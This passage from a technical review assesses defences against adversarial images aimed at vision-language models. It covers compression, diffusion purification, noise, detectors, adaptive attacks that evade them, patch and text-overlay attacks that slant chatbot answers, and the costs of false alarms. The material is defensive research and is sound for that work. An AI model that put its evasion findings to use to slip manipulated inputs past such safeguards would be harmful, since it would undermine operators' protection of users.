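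After 400 steps, the low-realism version scored only 7.7%. Part of the gap between the two versions arises because low-realism CRDR also makes unaltered photos harder to classify. The high-realism version kept 31% of its accuracy without an attack, and the low-realism version kept 17%. Other factors besides realism also matter. ELIC, which wasn't trained for realism, did slightly better than the more realistic HiFiC at 4/255 and slightly worse at 8/255.

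Räber and colleagues also placed CRDR in front of eleven classifiers from the top of RobustBench, a ranking of models by their resistance to attack, and it made all eleven less accurate. If compression removed perturbations in a way that these models couldn't, it should have improved their results.

### Attacking a diffusion model

Diffusion purification is harder to test because an attacker who wants exact gradients has to trace them back through every denoising step. Räber and colleagues quote results for two purifiers from *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023). Under a ten-step PGD attack at 4/255, ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.5% to 38.7% with DiffPure and from 66.2% to 42.2% with Lee and Kim's own purifier.

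These purifiers kept roughly half or more of their accuracy, far more than JPEG did, but the figures are probably too favourable. Testing with ten steps also made CRDR look more robust than it was. Räber and colleagues add that Lee and Kim tested their purifier with the attack that had worked on DiffPure, rather than designing a new one for it. In their own small test, Räber and colleagues doubled the budget to 8/255, and about 72% of attacks on the purifier succeeded, which left accuracy at around 20%.

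Nobody has settled the question, partly because the computation takes so long. Lee and Kim's purifier needs more than an hour to process 100 pictures on one graphics card, and an attacker may have to run it hundreds of times per picture. That might deter someone who wants to alter thousands of images, but it would matter less to someone who needs a single picture that many people will see.

In Fu and colleagues' adaptive test on VLMs, DiffCAP kept a clear lead over DiffPure. This suggests that purification kept some of its effect, but the same questions about the number of steps and the quality of the gradients apply.

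### Patches in place of an adaptive attack

Zhang and colleagues write that an attacker can defeat JPEG, noise and DiffPure by including them when optimising the picture. As evidence, they offer the version of their attack on MiniGPT-4 that changes only a visible patch, using Bailey and colleagues' moving-patch technique.

Without a defence, pictures with a patch got positive answers 54% of the time, compared with 18% for clean pictures. JPEG compression lowered the rate for patched pictures only to 52%, but DiffPure lowered it to 25%. The next table shows what share of each attack's effect each defence removed. "All" again means the rate fell to the clean baseline or below it.

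| Defence | Positive, faint perturbation | Positive, patch | Negative, faint perturbation | Negative, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 81% | 6% | all | 41% |
| DiffPure | 81% | 81% | all | 88% |

The patch clearly beat JPEG when the aim was a positive slant, as one would expect, because JPEG is designed to preserve what people can see. But against DiffPure the patch did little better than the faint perturbation, which contradicts the claim that patches improved the attack under every defence. Across three defences and three kinds of slant, the patch raised the success rate in six of the nine cases, made no difference in one and lowered it in two.

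The experiment also doesn't show what an adaptive attacker could achieve. Zhang and colleagues don't describe passing the patches through JPEG, noise or DiffPure during optimisation, so the patch seems to be a stronger attack that happens to survive compression rather than one designed to. DiffPure's good result has the same limitation, because an attacker who optimised a patch through the diffusion model might do much better than 25%.

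People can also see the patch, which defeats the purpose if the victim is meant to trust the picture. Zhang and colleagues call their adaptive tests preliminary and leave a stealthy adaptive attack as an open challenge. For JPEG, that challenge doesn't look very hard. Attackers have had a smooth version of JPEG since 2017, and their perturbations for MiniGPT-4 had a budget of 32/255, eight times the budget that defeated JPEG on ResNet50. Giving a chatbot's answers a chosen slant takes more precision than making a classifier pick a wrong label, so the attack might need more steps or succeed less often, but it would probably still work.

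### Averaging over noise and crops

Malik and colleagues came closer to a proper adaptive test of added noise on LLaVA-1.5. Noise substantially improved the model's scores even against their EOT attack, which covered the range of noise the defence would use. But they warn that the improvement doesn't extend to "fully white-box adaptive adversaries".

It isn't obvious what such an attacker would know that the EOT attacker doesn't. They might know the exact noise that the operator is about to add, and could then treat it as a fixed part of the picture and optimise around it. The operator can prevent this by drawing fresh noise each time. Alternatively, the attacker might know the same things as the EOT attacker but work harder, by averaging over more views or taking more steps. Since the operator can't prevent that, the protection would then depend on how much computation the attacker has.

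Averaging can defeat a defence completely, even when the attack wasn't designed to beat it. M-Attack crops the picture in different ways during optimisation, so the finished picture is prepared for cropping. It made Kadvil and colleagues' defence useless on LLaVA-1.5 when that defence relied on cropped copies alone.

### Evading a detector

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their response-profile detector for CLIP against attacks designed to evade it. The detector compares a picture with general prompts. The table shows its AUROC in ordinary tests, which used ViT-B/16, and in detector-aware tests, which used a closely related version of that encoder.

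| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, detector-aware | STL-10, ordinary | STL-10, detector-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.989 | 0.824 | 0.980 | 0.860 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.996 | 0.786 | 0.982 | 0.814 |
| Pixel shifting | 0.999 | 0.769 | 0.995 | 0.841 |
| Average | 0.995 | 0.793 | 0.986 | 0.838 |

Vashagh and Razavi-Far say that the detector, with an AUROC of 0.824, retains substantial discrimination, but an operator would probably see it differently. If the suspicion scores of clean and adversarial images follow bell curves of equal width, the detector would catch only about 37% of PGD attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. In the ordinary test on CIFAR-10, it caught 93% at that rate.

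The detectors that measure an embedding's distance from clean ones fared worse. Vashagh and Razavi-Far generated separate attacks against four such methods, including nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distance, and the detectors' average AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues had reported AUROCs of 0.97 or more for the same methods on CLIP, against attackers who weren't trying to evade them.

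Even the lower figures may overstate how well the detector protects against an attacker who knows about it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far give no settings for the detector-aware part of the attack, such as how much weight it placed on evasion, so nobody can judge how strong the attack was. They also don't report how many of the images still fooled CLIP. If some didn't, the attack put too much weight on evasion, and the lower figures understate the protection. The drop in AUROC is therefore good evidence that an attacker can weaken the detector, but a poor measure of how much protection is left.

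Fares and colleagues report a much better result for MirrorCheck, which generates a new picture from the model's caption and compares it with the incoming one. Their attacker knew the captioning model (UniDiffuser) and every generator and encoder that the detector might use. The attacker tried to make the model produce a chosen caption while keeping the incoming picture similar to the generated one.

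A caption consists of separate words, so gradients can't pass back through it from the image generator. Fares and colleagues used BPDA to get around this. They trained a small network on 34,000 examples to translate UniDiffuser's internal representation of a caption into the input format of the generator, Stable Diffusion. The attack used EOT to average over the detector's randomness, including the noise that the randomised version adds to its encoders' weights. It ran for 100 steps with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

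With three encoders, the detector classified about 95% of pictures correctly at the two lower noise settings. With seven or more, it exceeded 98% at every setting. At the highest noise setting, accuracy rose from 71% with a single encoder to 99% with ten. Fares and colleagues conclude that larger, randomised groups of encoders make the detector robust to adaptive attacks. They say it also withstood an adaptive attack with a different objective.

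These results are suspiciously good. When the attacker didn't try to evade MirrorCheck, the randomised detector with seven or ten encoders classified only 91% to 92% of UniDiffuser's pictures correctly, under the version of AttackVLM that doesn't use the model's answers. Trying to evade the detector should never make an attacker easier to catch, because setting λ to zero reproduces the ordinary attack. Either the pictures differed by chance, or the adaptive attack was weaker than the ordinary one.

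Gradient masking could explain such a weakness. The attack's gradients had to pass through the translating network, a diffusion model and up to ten encoders with altered weights. Fares and colleagues checked that the translating network led Stable Diffusion to produce sensible pictures, but a network can give sensible outputs and still have misleading gradients. Replacing the gradients with random numbers, as Räber and colleagues did for Hyperprior, would be a simple way to check. The accuracy figures also don't show how often the attack produced the target caption.

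The result could also be due to chance, because the test used only ten pairs of original and target pictures, over three runs with different random seeds. Even if the detector had caught all ten adversarial pictures in every run, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 26%.

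## Why might defences built for CNN classifiers fail on vision-language models?

Researchers developed JPEG defences, feature squeezing, randomised smoothing and DiffPure for image classifiers, usually CNNs. Zhang and colleagues warn that such defences may make a VLM worse at handling ordinary pictures, because VLMs have "very different architectures and output spaces". They argue this briefly and don't test it. Fares and colleagues report that the older defences fail to generalise to VLMs.

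Defences that compare or count labels need a redesign before a chatbot can use them, and one simple redesign did little better than guessing. Moderate JPEG compression also protected a vision transformer, the kind of encoder most VLMs use, far less than it protected a CNN. But no one seems to have tested the same defence against the same attack on both a CNN classifier and a chatbot. The claim that these defences fail because of the move to chatbots is therefore still a conjecture, as are the more specific worries about charts and slanted answers.

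### Comparing answers without a list of labels

A classifier gives every picture a probability for each label on a fixed list. Feature squeezing, which Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi introduced in 2017, depends on that list. The software makes a "squeezed" copy of the picture, for instance one with fewer colour levels, and runs the classifier on both versions. It then adds up the differences:

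distance = Σᵢ | *p*ᵢ(original) − *p*ᵢ(squeezed) |

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of label *i*. Suppose an attacked picture of a tank gets 0.05 for "tank", 0.90 for "ambulance" and 0.05 for "truck", while its squeezed copy gets 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. The distance is 1.5 out of a possible 2, so the detector flags the picture.

A chatbot might describe the first version as "a tank on a road" and the second as "an armoured vehicle driving past". Both are correct, yet they share almost no words. The detector therefore needs a way to measure how much the descriptions differ in meaning, and a threshold for how much difference is suspicious. Chatbots also vary their wording without any attack, as Qwen2.5-VL did when Kim and colleagues had it caption the same unaltered photos twice.

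An operator could bring back a fixed list by asking multiple-choice questions. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, did this to study how stable VLMs' answers are. They computed the probability of each option and measured the gap between the model's choice *o*₁ and the runner-up *o*₂:

margin = log *P*(*o*₁) − log *P*(*o*₂)

Agreement between answers is easy to define in this setting, but answers about clean pictures can also change when the picture is altered. When Wani and colleagues shifted pictures slightly, Qwen3-VL-2B's answer changed in 6.2% of trials, and 16.8% of pictures had at least one shift that changed the answer. Rotation changed 12.2% of answers. A detector that flagged every change would therefore raise many false alarms. A larger model wouldn't necessarily help. On a harder set of questions, rotation changed 15.9% of answers from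 the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 12.9% from the 4-billion-parameter version. Classifiers' outputs can also change when a picture is moved, so these figures don't show that chatbots are any worse.

### Voting over noisy copies

Open text causes more trouble for randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a guarantee for this method that depends on how far *p*₁, the share of copies that get the most common label, exceeds *p*₂, the share that get the runner-up. Suppose a chatbot words its answer differently for each of 100 noisy copies. Each answer then has a share of 1%, so *p*₁ equals *p*₂ and the guarantee disappears, even if all 100 answers mean the same thing.

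The operator could instead sort the answers into two categories, such as those with a web link and those without. The two shares then add up to 1, and the formula for the largest perturbation covered simplifies to σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*₁), where σ is the strength of the noise. If 98% of the noisy copies of a clean picture produce no link and σ is 0.25, the guarantee covers perturbations with an L2 norm of up to about 0.51, which is tiny compared with real attacks. Zhang and colleagues raised MiniGPT-4's rate of positive answers from 18% to 40% with perturbations limited to an L2 norm of 12, about what an 8/255 attack produces on a 224×224 picture. The guarantee also protects only the property that the operator chose to check, so it doesn't cover an attack that slants the answer without adding a link.

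Grouping answers by meaning is more flexible. SmoothVLM has a language model compare the answers to several partly hidden copies of an image and returns one from the majority. However, the theorem behind the classifier's mathematical guarantee requires each copy's label to be independent of the other copies. SmoothVLM's language model sorts the whole batch together, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. The method can still work without that guarantee, and in tests by Kadvil and colleagues it recovered most of the caption quality lost to attacks.

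### Four older defences on newer models

Fares and colleagues tested the older methods most directly, comparing them with MirrorCheck. They tried feature squeezing, DiffPure and two methods built on autoencoders, MagNet (2017) and PuVAE (2019). MagNet learns to rebuild clean pictures and flags any picture it rebuilds badly. PuVAE replaces the incoming picture with one rebuilt by a variational autoencoder, which also learns how the compressed codes of clean pictures are distributed.

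None of these defences could run on a captioning model without changes. Fares and colleagues adapted feature squeezing by comparing the caption of the original picture with the caption of the squeezed one. They trained the autoencoders for MagNet and PuVAE on ImageNet photos. The table shows the percentage of pictures that each method correctly classified as clean or attacked. Half the pictures were clean, so guessing would score 50%.

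| Model | Attack | Feature squeezing | MagNet | PuVAE | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | AttackVLM | 56 | 74 | 51 | 80 |
| UniDiffuser | AttackVLM, stronger | 65 | 85 | 70 | 81 |
| BLIP | AttackVLM | 52 | 60 | 50 | 71 |
| BLIP | AttackVLM, stronger | 57 | 65 | 80 | 76 |
| BLIP-2 | AttackVLM | 61 | 73 | 52 | 80 |
| BLIP-2 | AttackVLM, stronger | 61 | 85 | 72 | 83 |
| BLIP-2 | Attack-Bard | – | – | – | 79 |
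| Img2Prompt | AttackVLM | 51 | 56 | 50 | 67 |
| Img2Prompt | AttackVLM, stronger | – | 65 | 78 | 69 |
| LLaVA | Attack-MMFM | – | – | – | 67 |
| OpenFlamingo | Attack-MMFM | – | – | – | 65 |
| MiniGPT-4 | AttackVLM | 54 | 51 | 53 | 62 |

Feature squeezing did badly throughout, as one would expect if captions are harder to compare than labels. Another method in the same paper showed each picture to five different VLMs and flagged it if their answers diverged. It classified only 57% to 70% of pictures correctly, which supports the same explanation, though some attacks may also have gone undetected because they fooled several of the models in the same way.

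JailGuard's results complicate the explanation, because it also alters the picture and compares the model's answers, yet it scored 79% to 85% on the eight tests used for feature squeezing. The basic approach evidently can still work when the model answers in open-ended text. Its success seems to depend on how the software alters the picture, how many copies it makes and how it measures agreement between the answers.

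The type of model doesn't easily explain PuVAE's results. PuVAE was no better than guessing against the ordinary version of AttackVLM, but it classified 70% to 80% of pictures correctly against the stronger version on four of the same models. If the models' open-ended text answers were an obstacle, they would be one in both cases. MagNet, as Fares and colleagues describe it, doesn't use the model's answer at all, so the difficulty of comparing sentences can't explain its score of 51% on MiniGPT-4.

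DiffPure carried over to VLMs better than one might expect. Against the stronger attack on BLIP-2, its score of 83% matched DPS and beat CIDER, JailGuard and SmoothVLM, which were all designed for VLMs. DiffPure and PuVAE are purifiers, which normally repair images rather than flag them, so their scores depend on how Fares and colleagues turned them into detectors. The main description of the baselines leaves this out.

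Fares and colleagues adapted all four methods themselves while promoting a competing method, so they had little reason to tune the older ones carefully. Their comparison also doesn't include an ordinary classifier, so a low score could mean either that a method works poorly on VLMs or that it would have missed these attacks on any model.

The MirrorCheck paper also tests its detector, which was built for vision-language models, on CNN classifiers. The randomised version classified 86% to 99% of pictures correctly when AttackVLM targeted UniDiffuser, BLIP or BLIP-2, but only 72% to 86% when various attacks targeted two CNN classifiers, DenseNet and MobileNet. The attacks differ, so the gap may have several causes. One is probably that a caption gives MirrorCheck's image generator much more to draw from than a single label does, so open text can help a defender as well as hinder one.

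### Failures with the labels still in place

Older defences can also fail on a VLM's encoder even when the output is still a list of labels. CLIP can act as a classifier by matching a picture against short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog". Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, tested several defences on CLIP in this role. (This is a different group from the one behind DiffPure.) The table shows four earlier defences for image classifiers and the group's own method, CSR. TTE combines the model's outputs over altered copies of the picture, while HD and Anti-Adv each add a counter-perturbation.

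| Defence | 1/255, ten-step PGD | 4/255, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Low-pass filter | 35 | 31 |
| TTE | 24 | 12 |
| Anti-Adv | 34 | 3 |
| HD | 11 | 0 |
| CSR | 58 | 66 |

The figures are percentages of images classified correctly, across 16 datasets in the first column and six general ones in the second, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. Anti-Adv and HD gave almost no protection against the stronger attack. CLIP was choosing from a fixed list, so open-ended text output can't explain the failure. Stronger attacks have often defeated defences built for CNN classifiers on those classifiers too, so weak defences explain the result at least as well as a mismatch with the model does.

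### Correct descriptions with a chosen slant

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label is wrong, so a defence only has to restore the right label. But a chatbot can describe a picture correctly and still respond the way the attacker wants. Zhang and colleagues used altered pictures to make MiniGPT-4 give answers with a Republican slant 45% of the time and a Democratic slant 38% of the time. It never gave answers with either slant for unaltered pictures. Other altered pictures made it answer in French 79% of the time.

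Such attacks can evade both a detector that looks for wrong descriptions and any test that scores a defence by caption accuracy. They matter less for input transformations such as JPEG compression, which is applied the same way whatever the attacker's aim and removed most of the positive slant from MiniGPT-4's answers. It is not known whether a political slant or a change of language would be harder to remove.

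VLMs can also follow written instructions, which ordinary image classifiers can't do. Wani and colleagues placed text such as "Answer is", followed by an option's letter, on pictures, and Qwen3-VL-2B changed its answer 19.2% of the time. Random characters in the same place changed 6.4% of answers, and an empty box changed 4.3%, so most of the effect came from the text's meaning. But when the model had answered correctly and the text named a wrong option, it switched only 10.7% of the time.

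An attack that uses visible writing in an image involves no optimisation. Defences that remove faint perturbations are poorly suited to stopping it, because compression mild enough to keep a sign readable for the user will usually keep it readable for the model.

### Charts, documents and screenshots

Zhang and colleagues point out that DiffPure assumes the image resembles its diffusion model's training data, and that other kinds of image would require retraining, which may not be feasible. A model trained on photos of animals and furniture can restore fur or wood grain convincingly, but its training provides little basis for restoring a blurred digit on a chart as a 3 rather than an 8. The versions of MagNet and PuVAE that Fares and colleagues trained on ImageNet have the same limitation.

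The best evidence is indirect. DiffPure made LLaVA worse at answering questions about text in unaltered pictures. Those pictures were photos that contained writing, and a spreadsheet or a screenshot is even less like a typical photo. Zhang and colleagues' test doesn't help, because it used ten pictures from COCO and five from ImageNet, the everyday photos that suit DiffPure best. Their opening example of an attack is a stock chart, but they didn't report purifying one.

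The argument is plausible, but it applies to classifiers too. A classifier for X-rays would have the same trouble with a diffusion model trained on holiday photos. The practical difference is that a classifier's developer usually knows what pictures to expect, while a chatbot's users can upload anything. The argument doesn't apply to JPEG in the same form, because JPEG has no training set.

### Do attacks on transformers use different frequencies?

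JPEG removes high frequencies much more thoroughly than low ones. If attacks on transformers relied on lower frequencies than attacks on CNNs, JPEG would protect transformers less. Räber and colleagues found that JPEG at Q=75 restored most of their CNN's accuracy but almost none of their transformer's, which fits this explanation. Their result is the clearest evidence that architecture can affect how well a defence works, but it doesn't show that frequency is the reason.

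In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed all but the lowest frequencies from clean pictures and from versions attacked with a budget of 8/255, then restored the higher frequencies step by step. With only low frequencies present, CNNs classified the clean and attacked pictures about equally well. As higher frequencies returned, their accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures rose to around 40% and then fell to zero. Transformers were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones at low frequencies. Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks work through middle and high frequencies in CNNs and through low and middle frequencies in transformers.

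Older studies only partly agree. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that transformers withstood high-frequency perturbations better than CNNs, and that adding convolutional blocks to a transformer weakened this advantage. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) used an attack that shifts each wave pattern in an image. The distortion was mainly at high frequencies for ResNet50, a CNN, and at low frequencies for the other models. But in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021), perturbations from the DeepFool attack centred on low frequencies for two CNNs and spread over almost the whole frequency range for a transformer.

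Some of these studies measure which frequencies contain most of the perturbation, while others measure which part of the perturbation causes the model's errors, even if that part is small. Whether a frequency counts as high also depends on image size. The finest pattern that fits in a 32×32 CIFAR image repeats 16 times across its width, but 16 repeats would count as a low frequency in a 224×224 image, where the finest pattern repeats 112 times.

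All of these tests used image classifiers, whereas CLIP learned from pictures paired with text. Nie and colleagues found that CLIP's transformer encoder was more vulnerable to high-frequency attacks than to low-frequency ones, which makes it more like Chen and colleagues' CNNs than their transformers. When they blurred 1,000 ImageNet photos to remove middle and high frequencies, the embeddings of clean photos changed gradually, but those of attacked photos changed abruptly, even with an attack budget of 1/255. Attacks limited to low frequencies needed a budget of about 16/255 to do the damage that high-frequency attacks did at 2/255, and they left visible waves in the picture. Nie and colleagues say that training data and training method affect this frequency bias, as well as architecture.

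There is less evidence from complete VLMs. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) reports that middle- and high-frequency perturbations changed models' captions, but it left out low frequencies because the changes were visible, so its results can't be used to compare low frequencies with the other bands. Wani and colleagues compared low and high frequencies using 400 questions on Qwen3-VL-2B. PGD attacks limited to low frequencies succeeded 79% of the time and those limited to high frequencies 82%, which suggests that the weakness isn't confined to one band.

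Wani and colleagues' baseline for those success rates is surprisingly high. Plain random noise, at strengths from 1/255 to 16/255, changed about half of the model's answers whichever frequency band it was in. If that is right, optimisation added only about 30 percentage points. The baseline is also hard to reconcile with their finding that rotating a picture changed just 12% of answers, or with Malik and colleagues' finding that noise left LLaVA's performance on clean pictures largely intact. On present evidence, an operator can't assume that attacks on a chatbot's encoder use lower frequencies than attacks on a CNN, or that JPEG will be weaker for that reason.

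### Is the vision encoder the weak point?

There is a good argument that defences built for CNN classifiers should also work on VLMs. A VLM's encoder is an image model much like those that classify pictures, so if the encoder is the main weakness, cleaning the picture should help a chatbot as it helps a classifier. Malik and colleagues take this view. They must be right in the sense that the image can affect the language model only through the encoder, since the language model never receives the pixels. They also make the more interesting claim that the damage is already present in the encoder's output, so repairing this output restores the answer.

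One of their experiments strongly supports this. They trained LLaVA's projection and language model on attacked pictures but kept the standard CLIP encoder. Under their strongest attack, at 8/255, the model still scored zero on both captions and questions. Its average caption score on clean pictures also fell from 100.3 to 54.8. The language model couldn't learn to work around the damaged input, but replacing the encoder with one trained on attacked pictures helped a great deal. Warning the model in its prompt that the picture might be adversarial made little difference.

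Defences that act on the picture have also restored some VLMs. JPEG compression and DiffPure worked for MiniGPT-4, and added noise worked for LLaVA, at least when the attacker hadn't fully accounted for them. Nie and colleagues designed another such defence, CSR, around CLIP's encoder. It compares each picture's embedding with that of a blurred copy and, if the two differ too much, makes small changes to the picture that move its embedding towards the blurred copy's and away from the original's. When they tested it on LLaVA against V-Attack with a budget of 16/255, CSR raised the caption score from 21 to 64 and the question score from 23 to 66, on a scale where the undefended model scores 100 on clean pictures. The recovery was partial, but V-Attack had largely withstood moderate JPEG compression.

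Robustness transfers less well to a vision-language model when the image encoder learned it purely as a classifier. Malik and colleagues built one version of LLaVA around a transformer trained to classify attacked ImageNet pictures, and another around AdvXLCLIP-L, which was trained to match attacked pictures with text. Under the strongest attack, the first version had an average caption score of 7.3 and answered 10.1% of questions correctly, while the second scored 41.6 and answered 25.9% correctly. The first version's encoder was also smaller, and both versions rely on retraining rather than a test-time defence. This is still the best measured case of a classifier's protection losing much of its value in a chatbot.

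Weaknesses in the encoder also seem to explain how attackers spoil a model's description better than how they choose one. When Zini and colleagues attacked the encoder alone, they found choosing the description much harder, and a larger budget helped only with some models. Raising it from about 13/255 to 51/255 lifted the success rate from 9% to 25% on Qwen2.5-VL, but left it at about 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. Malik and colleagues attacked the whole of LLaVA, with 10,000 steps per picture, and got the caption they wanted almost every time. The language model's gradients may well help an attacker who wants a particular answer, but the two studies used different models and targets, so comparing them doesn't prove that the gradients made the difference.

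A defence that seems to repair the encoder's output might still leave a slant in the chatbot's answers. On MiniGPT-4, the embeddings of Zhang and colleagues' adversarial pictures had an average similarity of 0.58 to the originals, barely above the 0.54 for unrelated pictures, yet the model's answers were still about the right subject. Embedding similarity is evidently a poor guide to what the model will write. An operator who borrows a defence from image classification would have to test it on the chatbot's answers, including their tone.

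## What do these defences cost in ordinary use?

Nearly all the images people send to a chatbot are presumably harmless, so users notice a defence mainly through its side effects. Mild JPEG compression does little harm to photos, but heavy compression and purification make small text much harder to read. Detectors don't change the image, but when attacks are rare, almost every alarm is false. These defences add anywhere from a few thousandths of a second to more than half a minute per image.

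### Photos and small print

In *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how compression affects VLMs when nobody is attacking them. They compressed test images at four strengths with each of 11 compressors. The table gives the average loss from JPEG, in percentage points, for four open models. GQA tests answers to general questions about photos, POPE tests whether a model can tell if an object is present, SEED-Bench tests perception and spatial reasoning, and OCRBench tests text reading.

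| Model | GQA | POPE | SEED-Bench | OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Chat-7B | 8.7 | 6.4 | 9.9 | 23.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 9.6 | 7.3 | 10.1 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.3 | 18.4 | 18.0 | 33.5 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 7.2 | 22.8 | 7.2 | 25.9 |

Every model's performance dropped at least two and a half times as much on reading text as on general questions about photos. Larger models weren't consistently less affected. These figures average over mild and heavy compression, so an operator can't use them to estimate the loss at a particular setting such as Q=90, which could be far smaller. In Fu and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5, JPEG-DL lowered the caption score for clean photos by only 2% and the share of correct answers about text by 7%.

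Some of the loss is avoidable. Zhang, Xu and colleagues distinguish information that compression destroys from information that survives but that the model can't interpret because it has rarely seen such distorted pictures. A small trained adaptor improved results on compressed images by 10% to 30%. An operator who compresses every incoming image could train and add one.

In Räber and colleagues' tests, realism helped one learned compressor protect image classifiers, but a compressor that fills in plausible detail can also fill in the wrong letters. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the realistic HiFiC lowered scores by 51 points on OCRBench but only 6 on GQA, while ELIC, which stays closer to the original image, lowered them by 9 and 5. StableCodec, which uses a diffusion model, lowered them by 66 and 5. The compressors may not have covered the same range of file sizes, so the exact gaps are uncertain,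 but StableCodec did better than JPEG on general questions and much worse on text.

Diffusion purification has the same weakness. In Fu and colleagues' tests, DiffPure lowered LLaVA's caption score for clean photos by 8% and its share of correct answers to questions about text by 44%.

The available figures for added noise cover photos but not text. Malik and colleagues applied common kinds of image damage to clean pictures at five levels of severity. The table shows how far the scores of LLaVA with its standard encoder fell from the mildest level to the strongest.

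| Test | JPEG compression | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 11% | 34% |
| VQAv2, general questions | 10% | 19% |
| OKVQA, questions needing outside knowledge | 3% | 17% |

The types of damage match those in ImageNet-C, a widely used test collection. If the levels match too, JPEG quality fell from 25 to 7, and the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.08 to 0.38 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1. The losses compared with undamaged images are probably somewhat larger, because the mildest level already does some damage. Even so, LLaVA seems to tolerate very heavy JPEG compression of photos better than very heavy noise.

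Retraining can also make a model worse at reading text in images. In Malik and colleagues' tests without an attack, standard LLaVA scored 121.3 on COCO captions and answered 42.9% of TextVQA's questions about text correctly. With FARE, an encoder fine-tuned on adversarial images, the scores were 108.7 and 31.0%, relative drops of 10% and 28%. A model that ignores small changes in pixels may also miss small differences between letters. But a loss this large isn't inevitable. AdvXLCLIP-L, whose much larger training used adversarial images throughout, scored 120.3 and 39.0%.

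Research on document images suggests that newer models still need clear pictures. *CC-OCR V2* (2026) tested six leading models on real documents and found them sensitive to poor image quality and lighting. *Context-Independent OCR with Multimodal LLMs* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on isolated Japanese characters. Both matched a conventional text-reading service at 300 pixels per inch but fell behind it below 150. Isolated characters are a hard test because the model can't infer them from context, and the same is true of a digit in a price or account number.

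Neither study tested a defence. Evidence about charts is also limited, because OCRBench combines several kinds of reading into one score. An operator whose users upload charts would need to measure how often a defence changes the numbers the model reads from them.

### Why most alarms would be false

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector, which compares a picture with general prompts, caught 92.85% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 5%. Suppose a chatbot with a detector this good receives a million images a day, of which one in 10,000 is adversarial, a proportion assumed only for illustration.

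Of the 100 adversarial images, the detector catches about 93. But it also flags 5% of the 999,900 clean ones, which is 49,995. There are about 540 false alarms for every true one, and an image that sets off the alarm has less than a 0.2% chance of being adversarial. In general,

false alarms per true alarm = *f* × (1 − *r*) / (*d* × *r*)

where *f* is the false positive rate, *d* is the share of attacks caught and *r* is the share of images that are adversarial. If one image in 100 were adversarial, the same detector would raise only about five false alarms for every true one.

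If the chatbot refused every flagged image, it would refuse about one in every 20 ordinary pictures a user sent. If people reviewed the images instead, at one minute each, one day's flagged images would take them more than 800 hours.

The detector could flag at most one clean image in about 10,800 if it were to catch 92.85% of attacks and raise only one false alarm for each true one. For nine out of ten alarms to be genuine, the limit would be one in about 97,000. The 5% rate is more than 500 times the first limit and nearly 5,000 times the second.

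The operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the detector then misses more attacks. The next table shows the estimated effect for the same million images. The first row uses the measured detection rate. The others use rates calculated by assuming that the suspicion scores of clean and adversarial images follow bell curves of equal width, spaced to match the detector's AUROC of 0.987. Under that assumption, the detector should catch 93% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, which agrees with the measurement.

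| False positive rate | Clean images flagged | Attacks caught, out of 100 | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 93 | 540 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 79 | 126 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 52 | 19 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 28 | 3.5 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 13 | 0.8 |

The figures in the lower rows are rough because they depend on the extreme ends of the curves, where real scores often depart from a bell shape. Even so, a detector with an excellent AUROC could miss most attacks when its threshold is set to keep false alarms manageable.

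Accuracy on a balanced test doesn't show how many false alarms a detector would raise when attacks are rare. Fares and colleagues tested MirrorCheck on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, and its best accuracy was 99%. If it made equally many mistakes on both kinds, its false positive rate was 1%. With one attack in every 10,000 images, it would then raise about 100 false alarms for each attack it caught.

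Such tests are also too small to show that a detector is good enough. Fares and colleagues used 1,000 clean images in each run. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its true false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. To show with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, researchers would need about 30,000 clean images with no false alarms, and the images would have to resemble what users upload.

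A false alarm does less harm if it leads to something milder than a refusal. For example, an operator could purify only the flagged images. DiffPure lowered LLaVA's score on questions about text in clean pictures by about 16 percentage points. If a detector sent only 5% of clean pictures to DiffPure, the average loss would be less than one point, provided that it didn't flag pictures with text more often than others. Attacks that the detector missed would reach the model unpurified.

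### Running time

JPEG compression and added noise need no neural network, so they should barely delay an answer. Detectors based on CLIP embeddings are also fast. Vashagh and Razavi-Far timed several of these detectors on an A100 graphics card, processing one image at a time.

| Detector | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|
| Confidence in CLIP's chosen category | 6 |
| Distance from clean embeddings (nearest neighbours or Mahalanobis) | 6 |
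| Response profile, original image only | 13 |
| Response profile, original and three altered copies | 29–30 |

The full response-profile detector takes longest because it runs the image encoder four times. Skipping the altered copies of the image more than halves the time but weakens detection. Without the features that depend on those copies, the detector caught 87% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 93% for the full version.

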